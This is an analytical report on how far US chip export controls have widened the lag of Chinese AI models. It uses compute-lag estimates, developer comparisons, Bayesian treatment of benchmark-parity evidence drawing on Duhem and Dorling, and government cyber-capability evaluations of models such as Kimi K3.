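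Enforcement was also often slow. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put trade restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. The department had delayed the restrictions for months, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

Rhodium Group also estimates that if Washington stopped smuggling, closed off remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the American advantage in compute in 2027 would be twelvefold instead of sixfold. Doubling the advantage would add about two months to China's lag, according to the lag formula with the newer estimates of AI progress.

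### How long old chips matter

A ban on sales doesn't remove the chips China already has. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, according to CSIS. RAND argues that if Washington had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek might have had to train V3 on H20s, which have less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance.

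Slow rule-making lengthens the delay because buyers can stock up. In July 2024, news reports revealed an American plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, but the rule did not come until December. RAND thinks China used the interval to stockpile enough memory to keep its own chip production going for a while.

But old chips soon matter less, because the leaders' compute grows quickly. Suppose China had as much compute as the United States on the day of a total ban and never obtained another chip. If American compute grew fivefold a year, China would have a fifth as much after one year and a twenty-fifth after two. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell tenfold a year, Chinese models would be about five months behind after the first year and ten months after the second. So even a perfect ban would take a year to open a gap that benchmarks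 could reliably detect.

By ChinaTalk's count, the chips that Chinese companies had legally bought by October 2023 now provide less than 8 percent of their compute, so those chips can no longer explain how Chinese labs keep up. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer to have an effect, because a factory can use a machine for many years and its replacement may take years to develop.

### A China with better chip factories

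Miller gives the fullest description of a China without restrictions, and it concerns chipmaking. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first one in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure. Miller reasons that SMIC would then have bought many more, and that Beijing would have given it more public money. SMIC would probably have overtaken Samsung and Intel to become second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Western manufacturers, expecting lower profits, would have invested less. Better tools would also have helped China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory.

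Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. As Chinese memory production grows, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will become the main limit, partly because Huawei can't use the most advanced manufacturing processes. The restrictions on chipmaking therefore seem to have had a larger effect than those on chip sales.

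The least certain step in Miller's argument is what Beijing would have done without the controls. Chan (2026) argued in testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that American restrictions put China's chip program "into high gear". If so, China might have spent less on its own industry had it been free to buy foreign chips and machines. Miller takes the opposite view, citing the market for less advanced chips, where China faced few restrictions and still invested so heavily that Western companies held back from investing.

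Miller's scenario also starts too early to measure the effect of the controls in force since October 2022. The Dutch had already blocked the EUV sale by then. Without the later rules, SMIC would still have lacked EUV machines, but Chinese AI companies could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

An estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, comes closer to answering this question. IFP calculated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. If Nvidia could sell China unlimited H200s, that ratio would fall to between 1.2 and 6.7. Chinese labs could then build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 percent more money, and IFP expects Beijing would cover at least part of the difference.

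With the newer estimates again, the lag formula converts a 21- to 49-fold advantage into a lag of about 9 to 12 months, and a 1.2- to 6.7-fold advantage into a lag of under one month to six months. Perfectly enforced controls would therefore add between three and a half and eleven months compared with free sales of the H200. The real controls leaked, so their effect should be smaller.

Even that may be too high, because the calculation assumes that China would accept the chips. In 2026 Washington approved H200 sales, but Beijing held up many of them. Even without American controls, Chinese labs might not have been able to buy all the chips they wanted.

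### Developers who could buy any chip

Slower developers outside China, such as French and American companies, provide another comparison because they don't face the chip restrictions that Chinese developers do. The table shows how far behind several developers were on the Epoch Capabilities Index between spring 2024 and February 2026. Leading models gained about 15 points a year in that period, so a score can be converted into the date when the leaders' trend line reached it.

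| Developer | Country | Shortest lag (months) | Longest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | United States | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| **Anthropic** | United States | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| **DeepSeek** | China | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| **Alibaba** | China | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| **Mistral** | France | 4.6 | 17.8 |
| **Meta** | United States | 5.0 | 19.5 |

DeepSeek's shortest lag is below the four-month minimum in Epoch AI's US–China comparison because this method measures the distance to a trend line instead of to actual models.

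Mistral and Meta could buy Nvidia's best chips, yet both fell further behind than DeepSeek or Alibaba. A lag of seven months or more can therefore arise without export controls, so China's lag alone doesn't prove that the controls work. But subtracting Mistral's lag from DeepSeek's would imply that the controls made DeepSeek faster, which is implausible. Mistral is a much smaller business than Alibaba. Meta had more money and chips than almost anyone, so its lag was presumably due more to its management or priorities.

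A better comparison would be with a country that had China's engineers, money and electricity but no chip restrictions, but no such country exists. If China is better placed than France in most other respects, Mistral's lag can serve as a rough upper limit on how far China would have trailed without the controls, though that limit rules out very little. The comparison is also between single companies, whereas the national gap depends on whichever Chinese developer is doing best at the time, and a country with many strong developers has more chances of producing a good model.

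Researchers could also compare Chinese companies with one another. If chips matter, companies that stockpiled large numbers of them before the bans should have done better afterwards than those that didn't. DeepSeek's success fits this pattern. But its parent, High-Flyer, bought 10,000 A100s because it was already ambitious, rich and good at running large computer systems, and those qualities would have helped DeepSeek anyway.

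### What happened when the rules changed

The gap between American and Chinese models was widest after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H800 chips for the next seven months, until the US banned their sale to China in October. The gap later shrank. If changes in the gap measured the effect of the controls, this would mean that tighter controls helped China.

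However, GPT-4's lead was exceptional. According to Epoch AI, it led the index for roughly a year, while no model since has led for much more than three months. Even OpenAI's American rivals, which could buy as many chips as they could afford, took about a year to overtake it. A comparison that starts from such an unusual lead will probably find a narrower gap later, with or without export controls.

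Two measures moved in opposite directions after the H20 was restricted in April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were six to ten months behind for most of 2025 but only four to seven months behind in 2026, according to NDTV. Epoch AI found that the lag of the best open-weight models from any country had grown from three months to four. The findings might differ because of the tests or models chosen. Until analysts agree on whether the gap grew or shrank, they can't say much about how the H20 rule affected it.

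The performance of Chinese models in the first half of 2026 can't show what freer chip sales would do, because few H200s were shipped after the US approved their sale in December 2025. By early February the State Department was holding up licences while it pushed for a security review, according to ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, and Beijing was considering a quota of domestic chips for every H200 order. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still described successful shipments as highly uncertain.

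Washington announced its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026 (Haslam 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*). No Chinese model released so far can show the rule's full effect. CNBC reported that tighter access to Nvidia chips and the campaign against distillation could widen the gap through 2027 (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

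Timing comparisons are also hard to interpret because the gap influences the rules. American officials began reviewing remote access after Kimi K3 drew attention to it. If they tighten controls whenever Chinese models look strong, narrow gaps and strict rules will tend to coincide even if the rules work. A gap that was unusually narrow when officials acted may also widen even without the new rule, which would make the rule look effective.

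No econometric study seems to have estimated the controls' effect on the capability of Chinese models. The associations that Jin and colleagues found concern research topics and open-source activity. Synthetic control, a standard method, would combine data from several other countries into an artificial China that matched the real one before the policy began. The estimated effect would be the difference between the two afterwards. But no combination of other countries had an AI industry like China's. Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models also begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it has no earlier data to match.

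The controls may also have affected American labs, which makes American progress a poor baseline for judging the controls' effect on China. When Nvidia can't make enough chips to meet demand, those it doesn't sell to China can go to American companies. Without the controls, Chinese labs might have had more compute and American labs somewhat less, and both differences would have affected the gap.

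### Money, electricity and talent

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Chan testified that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft invested about $80 billion in 2025 alone. That is about four and a half times Alibaba's annual rate. If compute were proportional to spending, the lag formula would put Alibaba nearly five months behind even without chip restrictions. The spending gap is wider for smaller Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

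These figures suggest that much of the lag would exist even without the controls. But some of the difference in spending may be an effect of the controls, since a company that can't buy the chips it wants has less reason to raise money for them. In that case, attributing the whole difference to Chinese companies' lack of money would understate the controls' effect. Without the controls, DeepSeek would presumably have bought more chips, since its founder said that money had never been the company's problem, but startups with less funding might not have.

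China has an advantage in electricity. Chan reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 and has built the equivalent of the American grid in four years, while American data centers face a growing shortage of power. With free access to chips, China could have used this advantage fully, which is a reason to think it might have caught up or taken the lead. Even with the controls, cheap and plentiful power lets Chinese companies run more of the less efficient chips, so the controls hurt them less.

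China also has many capable researchers. According to Chan, they made up as much as half of those represented at top AI conferences such as NeurIPS in 2022. CSIS found that DeepSeek's technical staff had apparently studied and trained almost entirely in China. A growing supply of such people would narrow the gap under any chip policy, so part of the narrowing since 2023 may be unrelated to leaks in the controls.

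Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale compute harder to get, but may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. Chan did not estimate the slowdown in months.

### American models that the public could not use

The visible gap can also narrow because American models are missing from the comparison. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. This was an export control on models, separate from the rules on chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones. They were unavailable for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and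 Shutting AI Down*).

A comparison of the models available during those days would have shown a smaller American lead, even though Chinese developers had made no progress. The effect on most published figures was probably small, because indexes based on release dates still count a model after its developer withdraws it, and both models were available again before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16.

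Delaying a model's public release can distort the gap for longer. Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview in April but released Fable 5 to the public only in June, 37 days before Kimi K3, according to scaling01. Analysts who count only public models will therefore date part of the American advance about two months later than those who include restricted ones. If American companies routinely kept their best models private for two months and Chinese companies released theirs at once, a real lag of seven months would appear to be only five months.

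American developers may also slow down deliberately. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic's argument that the United States can accept slower AI development at home only if China slows down too. Under such a policy, the gap could stay the same or shrink even if the controls were working, because American companies would be using part of their lead to move more cautiously.

Keeping models private might also have the opposite effect, widening the gap some months later. Chinese developers can't distill a model they can't access, so a longer wait before release could delay their next models.

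## How much a convergence result should change one's mind

Suppose someone with no firm view on the export controls reads that a public index puts the best Chinese model less than 3 percent behind the best American one. How much this should persuade them that the controls are failing depends largely on what they believe about the index.

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of assumptions behind a prediction. Newton, for example, thought that light was a stream of particles, and his theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, expected such a result to rule out particles, but Duhem pointed out that Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about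 how air and water act on the particles, and that the mistake might be in those assumptions.

Effective controls will produce a gap in scores only if the index contains enough tasks that take a lot of compute. A small gap may therefore mean that the controls are failing, or that the index consists mostly of tasks that need little compute.

A reader who doesn't know which kind of index it is can average over the possibilities. If A is the assumption that the index consists mostly of cheap tasks, then

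P(result | reading) = P(A) × P(result | reading and A) + P(not A) × P(result | reading and not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Dividing this average for one reading by the same average for the other gives the likelihood ratio, as Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, did for cases from the history of science. The formula gives A the same probability under both readings. That seems reasonable here, because the contents of an index don't depend on whether American chip policy works.

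### A worked example

The failure reading and the cheap-match reading can both be true, so this example compares the failure reading with the version of the cheap-match reading in which the controls do widen the gap. The controls are called "failing" in the first case and "working" in the second. All the probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

If the controls are failing, let the probability of a gap under 3 percent be 0.9, whatever the index contains. If they are working, let it be 0.9 on an index of mostly cheap tasks, which followers soon match anyway, and 0.2 on any other index. For a reader who sees an 80 percent chance that the index is mostly cheap,

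P(result | working) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.76, or about 1.2. If this reader began with even odds, the probability that the controls are failing rises to 54 percent. For a second reader, who sees only a 20 percent chance that the index is mostly cheap,

P(result | working) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The ratio is now about 2.6, and even odds become 73 percent.

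The two readers saw the same result and began with the same opinion of the policy, but one moved by 4 percentage points and the other by 23, only because they disagreed about the index. How far the result moves a reader therefore depends almost entirely on what the reader believes about the index. A reader certain that a high score takes little compute would not move at all, and one certain that it doesn't would reach 82 percent.

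If scoring well on the index probably takes little compute, the result also does little to settle an existing disagreement. With the first reader's likelihood ratio, a critic who was 80 percent sure that the controls were failing becomes 83 percent sure, and a supporter who put the chance at 20 percent raises it to 23 percent.

The next table varies the other inputs one at a time. Each cell gives the likelihood ratio, followed by the probability that someone who began with even odds should then assign to the controls failing.

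| Changed input | 80% chance that the index is cheap | 20% chance that the index is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.2 (54%) | 2.6 (73%) |
| **If the controls work, parity on an expensive index has probability 0.05 instead of 0.2** | 1.2 (55%) | 4.1 (80%) |
| **If the controls work, parity on an expensive index has probability 0.4** | 1.1 (53%) | 1.8 (64%) |
| **If the controls work, parity on a cheap index has probability 0.6 instead of 0.9** | 1.7 (63%) | 3.2 (76%) |
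| **If the controls are failing, China may still trail on expensive tasks for other reasons** | 1.1 (52%) | 1.8 (65%) |
| **If the controls work, there is a 20% chance that China would otherwise be ahead** | 1.1 (53%) | 2.0 (67%) |

When the index probably consists of tasks that need little compute, the only one of these changes that matters much is lowering the chance that followers match such tasks while the controls are working. That chance depends on how long ago the tasks came to need so little compute. With a tenfold shortage of compute and the newer estimates of AI progress, the lag formula predicts that a Chinese lab would take about seven months to match a new capability. A probability of 0.9 therefore suits tasks that American models mastered a year ago better than tasks they mastered last month.

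The last two rows correct simplifications that favored the critics. The example assumed that if the controls are failing, the probability of parity is 0.9 on every index, but that holds only if China has caught up on everything. China could also trail on expensive tasks because it has less money, even if the controls do nothing. If these two cases are equally likely, the probability of parity on an expensive index falls to 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. The last row allows for the possibility that China would have taken the lead without the controls and is level because of them, in which case parity is likely even though the policy works.

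### Whether to blame the policy or the test

If US and Chinese models reach parity on an index that supporters of the controls thought took a lot of compute to do well on, those supporters can lose some confidence in the policy or decide they were wrong about the index. Dorling studied a similar choice in astronomy. Astronomers had observed that the Moon was gradually speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived this from Newton's theory. John Couch Adams then found a mistake in the calculation, so the theory no longer explained the observations. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary assumption that other influences, such as tidal friction, were too small to matter.

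To see whether this was reasonable, Dorling guessed what a scientist of the time would have believed. He gave Newton's theory a probability of 90 percent and the auxiliary assumption 60 percent. He also supposed that only 2 percent of the belief in rival theories went to those that could explain the Moon's motion without outside influences. By his formulas, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 89.7 percent, while that of the auxiliary assumption falls to about 0.3 percent.

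Newton's theory lost little probability because almost none of its rivals could explain the observation either. It didn't need to start out more probable than the assumption. When Dorling started with 60 percent for the theory and 90 percent for the assumption, the theory fell only to 56 percent, while the assumption fell to 7 percent.

Dorling thought theories in the social sciences rarely have this protection. Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they rose. Marxists could find reasons for this, but rival theories had predicted the rise, so Marx's theory still lost much of its credibility.

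The claim that export controls are working is more like Marx's theory than Newton's, because its main rival directly predicts parity. A supporter might start out 90 percent sure that the controls are working and see a 20 percent chance that the index is easy to score well on. With the inputs of the worked example, parity should lower the supporter's confidence in the controls to 77 percent and raise the probability that the index is easy to 45 percent. The supporter is partly justified in blaming the index, but should also become less confident that the controls are working.

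### Why ten reports of parity are not ten times the evidence

If ten reports of parity were independent, a reader could multiply their likelihood ratios. The combined ratio would be 5.4 for a reader who thinks the indexes are probably easy to score well on, and about 17,000 for one who thinks they probably aren't, which would practically settle the matter for the second reader.

But the reports may share the same weakness. Suppose that the ten indexes are either all cheap or all expensive, and that their results are otherwise independent. If the controls are working and the indexes are expensive, the chance of parity on all ten is 0.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in ten million. Ten reports of parity therefore leave two serious possibilities, which are that the controls are failing or that the indexes are cheap. Both predict the ten results equally well, so more reports of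 the same kind can't separate them. The ratio can never exceed

1 / P(the indexes are cheap)

| Evidence | 80% chance that the indexes are cheap | 20% chance that the indexes are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| **One report** | 1.2 (54%) | 2.6 (73%) |
| **Ten reports, multiplied as if independent** | 5.4 (84%) | 17,000 (over 99.9%) |
| **Ten reports from indexes that are all cheap or all expensive** | 1.25 (56%) | 5.0 (83%) |

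Actual benchmarks fall between these extremes, and several researchers have measured how much they overlap. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 12 benchmarks on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of July 2026, using 96 model configurations. The same model can appear more than once with different settings. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.79, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A single component, in effect one general score, accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation.

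*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. Its data also came from Artificial Analysis, so this result is not independent confirmation either. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, studied 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found substantial redundancy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which benchmarks agreed less, with an average correlation of 0.56.

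A standard formula in statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra measurements. If n measurements are equally precise and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten measurements with a correlation of 0.79 are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.7.

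These figures probably exaggerate the overlap among reports about the best models, because the studies include both weak and strong models, and newer models tend to beat older ones on everything. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Benchmarks can consistently show that a 2026 model is better than a 2024 one and still give conflicting results for two models from the same month, as CAISI's did for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Ten reports about leading models may therefore be worth more than 1.2 independent reports, though still fewer than ten.

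Reports about the same model can also depend on one another. Most claims of parity in July 2026 were about Kimi K3. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, this could have raised its scores on many tests at once, and each new score would partly reflect the same training.

### Results that somebody chose to report

Readers may also see only the tests on which a model did well. Suppose a developer runs three tests and publishes the best result. Each test independently has a 20 percent chance of being one that a model can do well on with little compute, so the chance of parity on each is 0.34 if the controls are working. The chance of parity on at least one of the three is 1 − 0.66³, or 0.71. If the controls are failing, it is 0.999. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.4, compared with 2.6 for a single test that the developer chose in advance. If the developer picks the best of ten tests,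 the ratio is 1.02, and the published result provides almost no evidence about the controls.

The unpublished results could reverse the conclusion. If the other nine tests showed wide gaps, the full set would be strong evidence against the claim that Chinese models match American ones on everything. A reader who saw only the published score would instead become slightly more confident in that claim.

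*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) is a collection of articles written for CIA analysts. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses made-up evidence about whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question is useless, because he might promise retaliation or rule it out whatever he planned to do. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are informative, because they are more likely if Iraq is preparing to retaliate. A developer's announcement of parity has some of the same weakness as Saddam's statement, because the company would like to make it whether or not it had reached parity.

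The chapter also advises analysts to look for what is absent. An enemy's failure to take a step needed for an attack may reveal more than the steps it has taken. Similarly, when a developer leaves out a well-known hard test that its competitors report, readers have reason to suspect a poor result, though the developer may not have run the test.

A developer's admission that its model trails is more credible than a claim of parity because the admission goes against its commercial interest. DeepSeek's estimate that V4 Pro was three to six months behind is therefore stronger evidence of a lag than the model's favorable benchmark scores are of parity.

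Journalists and analysts also select results, even when they have no stake in the model. They report that a Chinese model has caught up, but usually not that one remains seven months behind. A reader who counts headlines will therefore see more parity than someone who follows one index from month to month.

### A measured lag is ambiguous too

The same reasoning applies to supporters who cite a lag as proof that the controls work. Their uncertain assumption is about what would have happened without the controls. Suppose the probability of a clear lag is 0.9 if the controls are working. If they are failing, suppose it is also 0.9 if China would have trailed anyway, but 0.2 if China would have drawn level.

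This calculation uses the numbers from the worked example with the two sides exchanged. If there was an 80 percent chance that China would have trailed even without controls, a measured lag is only 1.2 times as likely if the controls work as if they don't, which raises a 50 percent belief that they work to 54 percent. If that chance was 20 percent, the ratio is 2.6 and the belief rises to 73 percent. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on what one believes would have happened without controls, and little on the lag itself.

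Without export controls, China could plausibly have caught up, given its engineers and electricity, but Mistral's and Meta's long lags make it plausible that China would have trailed anyway.

A steady lag may be slightly worse for supporters' case than this calculation implies. If the controls slow the growth of China's compute, the lag formula predicts a lag that lengthens each year. A steady lag could mean that the controls aren't slowing that growth, or that faster progress in algorithms or more distillation has hidden their effect.

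### Four kinds of result

Under Heuer's rule, evidence that fits every hypothesis has no diagnostic value. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* refines the rule by suggesting that analysts estimate how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis.

The table does that for four kinds of result, again with illustrative probabilities. Except in the last row, the ends of each range correspond to an 80 percent and a 20 percent chance that the uncertain assumption holds. A ratio above 1 favors the view that the controls are failing, and a ratio below 1 favors the view that they are working.

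| Result | Probability if failing | Probability if working | Likelihood ratio | Even odds of failure become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity on a public index** | 0.9 | 0.34 to 0.76 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 54% to 73% |
| **Parity reported by the developer, from the best of three tests** | 0.999 | 0.71 to 0.99 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 50% to 58% |
| **A steady lag on a difficulty-adjusted scale** | 0.34 to 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 27% to 46% |
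| **Parity on cheap tasks and a gap on expensive ones** | 0.45 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 36% to 50% |

Parity on a public index deserves some weight if there is independent reason to think the index contains many tasks that require a lot of compute, and very little otherwise. Parity that a developer reports deserves less weight than parity on a public index, unless the developer named its tests beforehand and published all the results.

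A difficulty-adjusted scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index greatly reduces doubt about the test, so parity on it would be stronger evidence against the controls than parity on an ordinary index. But a lag on such a scale still leaves doubt about what would have happened without the controls, so the range for a lag is as wide as the range for parity on a public index.

CAISI found the mixed pattern. The table gives this pattern a probability of 0.1 if Chinese models match American ones on everything, and 0.8 if they match only on tasks that need little compute. The pattern therefore favors the second claim by a ratio of 8, far more than anything else in the table. But the controls may be failing even if the second claim is true, because China could be short of compute for other reasons. Someone who already believes that should give the pattern a probability of 0.8 whether or not the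 controls work, so it shouldn't change their mind about the policy. Someone else might think that, if the controls are failing, Chinese models are equally likely to match on everything or only on tasks that need little compute. They should give the pattern a probability of 0.45 if the controls are failing, and if they started at even odds, their probability of failure falls to 36 percent.

A pattern across tests can still contain information that an overall score loses. Zhu withheld each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. Predictions from three factors were somewhat more accurate than those from a single general score, though the advantage disappeared with some statistical methods. But the result suggests that researchers shouldn't discard individual results just because one factor explains most of the variation.

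### What invented probabilities can show

One objection is that these calculations prove nothing because their inputs are made up. Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, objects to Bayesian treatments of auxiliary assumptions on similar grounds. If the probabilities are only one person's degrees of belief, other people have no reason to accept the calculation's conclusion about which assumption to blame.

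Sober contrasts such cases with a medical test. Two companies make tuberculosis tests, and each has tried its test on 1,000 people with the disease and 1,000 without. One test was positive for 997 people with the disease and 2 without it, and the other was positive for 990 with it and 5 without. A new patient then tests positive, but nobody knows which test the doctor used. The doctor doesn't need to guess how likely it is that each test was used, because the result favors tuberculosis either way, by a ratio of about 500 with one test and about 200 with the other.

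Parity on an index lacks this advantage. In the worked example, its ratio is 1 if scoring well on the index takes little compute and 4.5 if it doesn't, so the conclusion depends on which is true. Researchers also can't calibrate the result against large samples of countries with and without export controls. The objection is therefore right that the figures of 54 and 73 percent are not findings about the controls.

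The calculation can still show what someone must believe to draw a given conclusion. Suppose a critic begins with even odds and concludes from one parity result that the controls are 90 percent likely to be failing. Parity must then be nine times as likely when the controls are failing as when they are working. If its probability is 0.9 when they are failing, it can be at most 0.1 when they are working. If followers still match low-compute indexes 90 percent of the time under working controls, the critic must be at least 89 percent sure that this index isn't one of them, even if working controls make parity on a high-compute index impossible.

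Supporters who dismiss the result make a similar commitment. To keep the ratio below 1.1 with the worked example's inputs, they must be at least 88 percent sure that scoring well on the index takes little compute. Either side may be able to defend such confidence, but only with evidence about the index, not with opinions about chip policy.

Dorling also accepts that his inputs are guesses, so he says the conclusions must hold under reasonable changes to them. The table of changed inputs applies this test. No precise figure holds, but the claim that a parity result is weak evidence when the index probably takes little compute to score well on holds under most of the changes. That claim is weakest if followers are slow to match tasks that need little compute.

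Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the Bayesian approach doesn't solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame, and that scientists often solve it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Separate testing would help with benchmarks too. If researchers established how much compute an index's tasks require, readers would know whether the ratio in the worked example is 1 or 4.5 and wouldn't need to average over the two.

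### Whether the argument excuses any policy

Critics may also object that a supporter of any failing policy could blame the test. Duhem's argument can seem to permit this, since logic alone never determines which assumption to give up. But Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that this reading is mistaken. Duhem's claim that an experiment cannot conclusively refute an isolated hypothesis doesn't imply that scientists can always save the hypothesis by changing something else.

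Duhem thought that scientists also need "good sense". His example was the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who had defended the particle theory of light for years by adding corrections and hypotheses. Biot gave the theory up after Foucault's experiment, although he could have added another hypothesis without contradicting himself. Duhem warned that vanity and self-interest delay such decisions, which is relevant to the debate over export controls because Nvidia, Anthropic and the Commerce Department all have a stake in it.

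When Chinese models reach parity on an index, a supporter of export controls who thought beforehand that high scores on it probably required little compute should lose little confidence in the controls. A supporter who thought they probably required a lot should lose much more. Deciding afterwards that they must have required little doesn't restore that confidence, because the averaging formula uses the probability from before the result.

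Explaining away a result also limits how a supporter of the controls can use later ones. If supporters dismiss Chinese models' catching up on an index because the index is too easy, they can't treat a small American lead on it a few months later as strong evidence for the controls.

Several parity results are stronger evidence against the controls when a supporter has to explain each one separately. Suppose that Chinese models reach parity on three indexes with different kinds of tasks, and that a supporter had given each index an independent 20 percent chance of being one where parity takes little compute. Each result then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 against the controls working, and the three unrounded ratios multiply to about 18.5. Someone who began with even odds should now think it only 5 percent likely that the controls are working. If the three indexes share most of their tasks,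 however, the supporter is making the same excuse three times, and the combined ratio can't exceed 5.

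## Observations that separate the readings better

More parity reports from similar indexes would add little, so the debate needs other kinds of evidence. An observation can help show whether Chinese models match American ones on everything or only on tasks that need little compute, but tell us nothing about whether export controls have widened the gap. Each observation therefore needs a separate likelihood ratio, or factor, for each question. A factor above 1 means the observation supports the claim, and the underlying probabilities are again rough guesses.

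### Whether the gap grows with the task

Critics of the controls usually assume that Chinese models have caught up across the board, which implies a small gap on every kind of task. If followers match only tasks that need little compute, the gap in scores should be small on tasks American models could already do a year ago and wide on those they have only just become able to do. The lag in months could still be the same for both. The lag formula gives the same lag for every new capability, unless distillation or better algorithms save followers less compute on demanding tasks.

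Developers rarely disclose how much compute a capability took to train, so evaluators use task length as a stand-in. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short hacking tasks and 100 million on a simulated corporate network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

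| Model | Lag on short tasks | Lag on the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.2** | 4 months | Just under 7 months |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 5 months | More than 7 months |

The short tasks range from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the same four-month-old American models at every level, so its lag grew with the length of the work but not with the expertise required. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also notes that a model may stall either because it can't do a particular step or because it can't stay focused on a long task.

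The contrast is sharper for Kimi K3, which by scaling01's count beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Fable 5 on 12. A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI reported much weaker results on hacking. Most of the scores below come from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder.

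| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench score** | 32% | 76% |
| **ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control** | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| **Average step reached in the network attack** | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. According to TechInformed, ExploitBench gives credit for 16 stages of progress, so K3's score of 32 percent is not the share of its attacks that succeeded.

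Part of the 44-point difference is probably an ordinary lag. American models improved at hacking unusually fast in 2026. GPT-5.5, from April, scored 41 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests, and by July the leaders averaged 76 percent. At that pace, a model only a few months behind will trail by many points. K3 scored below GPT-5.5, which puts it roughly three months or more behind on this test. Its lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index is at least that long.

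### Compute, filtered answers or a missing specialism

Other causes could produce the same hacking scores. For example, Moonshot may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, which Anthropic's filters keep largely free of advanced hacking. The testers also switched off some safeguards on the American models, so they measured abilities that nobody could have distilled through the public service. But Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

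*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, offers a partial check. Irregular ran K3 on three sets of hacking tasks. K3 did well on the short technical tasks and was the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to solve any of the longer attack scenarios. It made some progress on open-ended problems involving real software but solved none. A model with little hacking in its training data should have struggled with the short tasks too, and Irregular concludes that K3 is limited more by unreliability on long tasks than by a lack of basic knowledge. But Anthropic's filters are aimed at advanced requests, so they might have let through enough basic material for K3 to handle the short tasks.

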